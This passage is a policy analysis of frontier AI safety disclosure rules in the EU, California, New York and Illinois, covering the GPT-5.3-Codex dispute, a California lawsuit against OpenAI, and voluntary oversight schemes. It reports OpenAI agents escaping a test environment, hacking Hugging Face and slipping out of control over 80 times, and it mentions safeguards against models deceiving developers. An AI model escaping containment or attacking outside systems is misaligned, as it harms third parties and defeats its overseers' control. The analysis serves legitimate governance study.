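Under that chapter, a signatory gives the EU's AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. The signatory has to publish summaries of these documents only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the AI Office could calculate a filing rate but the public can't. The code's signatories include Mistral, which has not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

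The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and most of the duties in Illinois's SB 315 start a year later. DLA Piper (2026) described the three state laws as very similar in scope and substance, apart from the Illinois audits.

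| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025 |
| Must a large developer publish its safety framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only a summary, if necessary (under the code) |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | No |
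| Who enforces it? | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor examines whether the developer complies with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that auditors must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts of interest. The developer must post a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days.

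Such an audit could establish whether the company followed its published framework. But the company still writes the framework, so it could pass with a weak one, much as a chemical plant with modest targets could pass certification under Responsible Care.

California's SB 53 doesn't create a public register of the developers it covers, so there is no official total for calculating what share of them file. New York requires developers to register from November 2026. Illinois requires them to file annual statements of identity and ownership from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. If the two states publish lists of these developers, outsiders could count how many have published a framework.

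Congress could override some of these duties, since federal law prevails over SB 53 where the two conflict. President Trump has signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

### Publications under SB 53 and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Several companies wrote or revised documents in response to the state laws. xAI revised its framework to comply with SB 53, and Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025 while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315. Mondaq describes OpenAI's framework as voluntary but designed to match the three states' requirements.

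A company with two frameworks could put its ambitious promises in the voluntary one and its minimum obligations in the one the law requires. It could then drop an ambitious promise without risking a fine for violating the legally required one. Readers therefore need to know which framework is legally binding.

The first public allegation of a breach of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the company's first launch that it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards at that level to prevent a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had graded the Seoul frameworks, claimed that OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place.

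OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and had used the model's safety report to clarify it. OpenAI also conceded that it had no definitive test for such independence and relied on indirect ones. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, didn't find the wording ambiguous.

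OpenAI's explanation would be more convincing if the company had clarified the framework before the release. A company that can reinterpret its thresholds when it reports on a model that has reached them has nearly as much freedom as one that can rewrite them. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for breaking a framework, so OpenAI's sincere belief about what its wording meant might not be a complete defence.

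No court has ruled on the allegation. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a different matter. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month. He said that developers have a responsibility to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks, even during testing (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

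The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models and failed to follow its own internal policies. The complaint's cover cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. SB 53 may still be relevant to the case, because an unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another law.

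SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. Most of its definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The state could argue that the exception for tests does not apply because OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, not whether they would deceive the company, but it would still have to prove the increased risk. In August, OpenAI asked for a broader law that would require developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could breach outsiders' security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

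California's complaint states that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with mostly public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the Hugging Face hack (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

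The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The court could count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. The state has also asked the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company far more. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

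Other states have also relied on general laws, which let them act without waiting for a disclosure statute. In August, fifteen attorneys general led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026) warned OpenAI in a letter that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They asked it to preserve its records and stop the kind of test that had led to the attack. But these cases concern how OpenAI tested its models and what it told the public, so they give little evidence on whether a legal duty to publish safety reports makes developers publish them.

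The European Commission sent its first binding requests for information to AI developers in August 2026, the same month it gained the power to fine them. It can fine a developer that withholds the information or gives misleading answers. A request isn't a finding that a developer broke the law, and the Commission has not announced a ruling against any developer under these duties.

### New voluntary arrangements and the FINRA model

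The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House in September 2026, according to CBS News. They promised "robust internal controls", and the accord also covers an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. An outside auditor would improve on the Seoul pledge, which had none. But if the auditor reports only to the company, the public won't learn from the audit whether the company kept its promise.

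In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company and check its safety practices. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see tests and decisions that a company never publishes. How useful they are will depend on who chooses them, which files they can open and whether they can publish criticism without the company's consent. The pledges carry no legal penalty if a company later restricts the evaluators' access.

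Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for AI similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers. FINRA is a private non-profit that charges its members fees, but federal law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees FINRA, approves most of its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

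| | Duty | Checker | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Maintain internal controls | Outside auditor | None in law |
| Embedded evaluators | Admit outsiders to the company | The evaluators | None in law |
| FINRA | Follow its rules and supply records | FINRA, under the SEC | Fines, suspension or expulsion |

Compulsory membership changes how a company responds to penalties. In the earlier numerical example, a firm left a scheme because reporting would have led to a net loss of 3 and staying silent would have led to an expected loss of 6. If leaving meant closing a business worth 100, the firm would stay and report.

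Expulsion from FINRA is much more serious than delisting by the UN Global Compact, since a delisted company can stay in business. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. An AI standards body would need a law requiring developers to be members to have comparable power. If developers could leave whenever they liked, the body would resemble the Equator Principles more than FINRA.

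### The case for keeping disclosure voluntary

Companies can act faster than legislatures. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, more than two years before SB 53 took effect, and the Illinois audits won't begin until 2028. A developer that discovers a new danger can add a test for it without waiting for a new law. But this helps only if the company wants to act. On a strict count, six of the sixteen original Seoul signatories still had no framework for severe risks long after the deadline.

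Flexibility is a stronger argument, because nobody yet knows which safety tests work best. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) warns that early rules may entrench ineffective practices, while late ones may leave the public exposed to serious risks. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence, because the law lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose what they do. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended that the state "trust but verify".

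Critics doubt that California does enough to check that AI developers comply. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concluded that the law secures only "disclosure of intent". SB 53 does protect employees who report violations. Outsiders can also sometimes find possible breaches in public documents, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows, but they are much less likely to notice a breach that leaves no public trace. The missing clinical trial results showed that a duty may achieve little if no one enforces it.

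A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. A developer can avoid the risk of a fine for continuing to train a model by writing "we may stop training" instead of "we will stop training". The requirement to justify material changes in public makes it easier to see when a company weakens its promises, but doesn't prevent it from doing so. A legal minimum for each framework would prevent this, but would also reduce the flexibility that companies want. Lawmakers have so far preferred the more modest approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that state bills close to existing industry practice had become law, while more ambitious ones had failed.

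Companies also have good reasons to withhold some information, such as commercial secrets and details that could help someone build a weapon. xAI sued to block a separate California law on disclosing training data, arguing that such data are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported.

But developers can withhold information from the public and still share it with the government or independent auditors. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents and exempts their confidential submissions from public records requests. The Illinois audits go further, because an independent expert will check compliance even when the public sees only a redacted report.

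It may be hard to find enough auditors with the right expertise and no ties to the companies. *Trust but Verify* had one contributor who has since joined Anthropic and another who has joined OpenAI.
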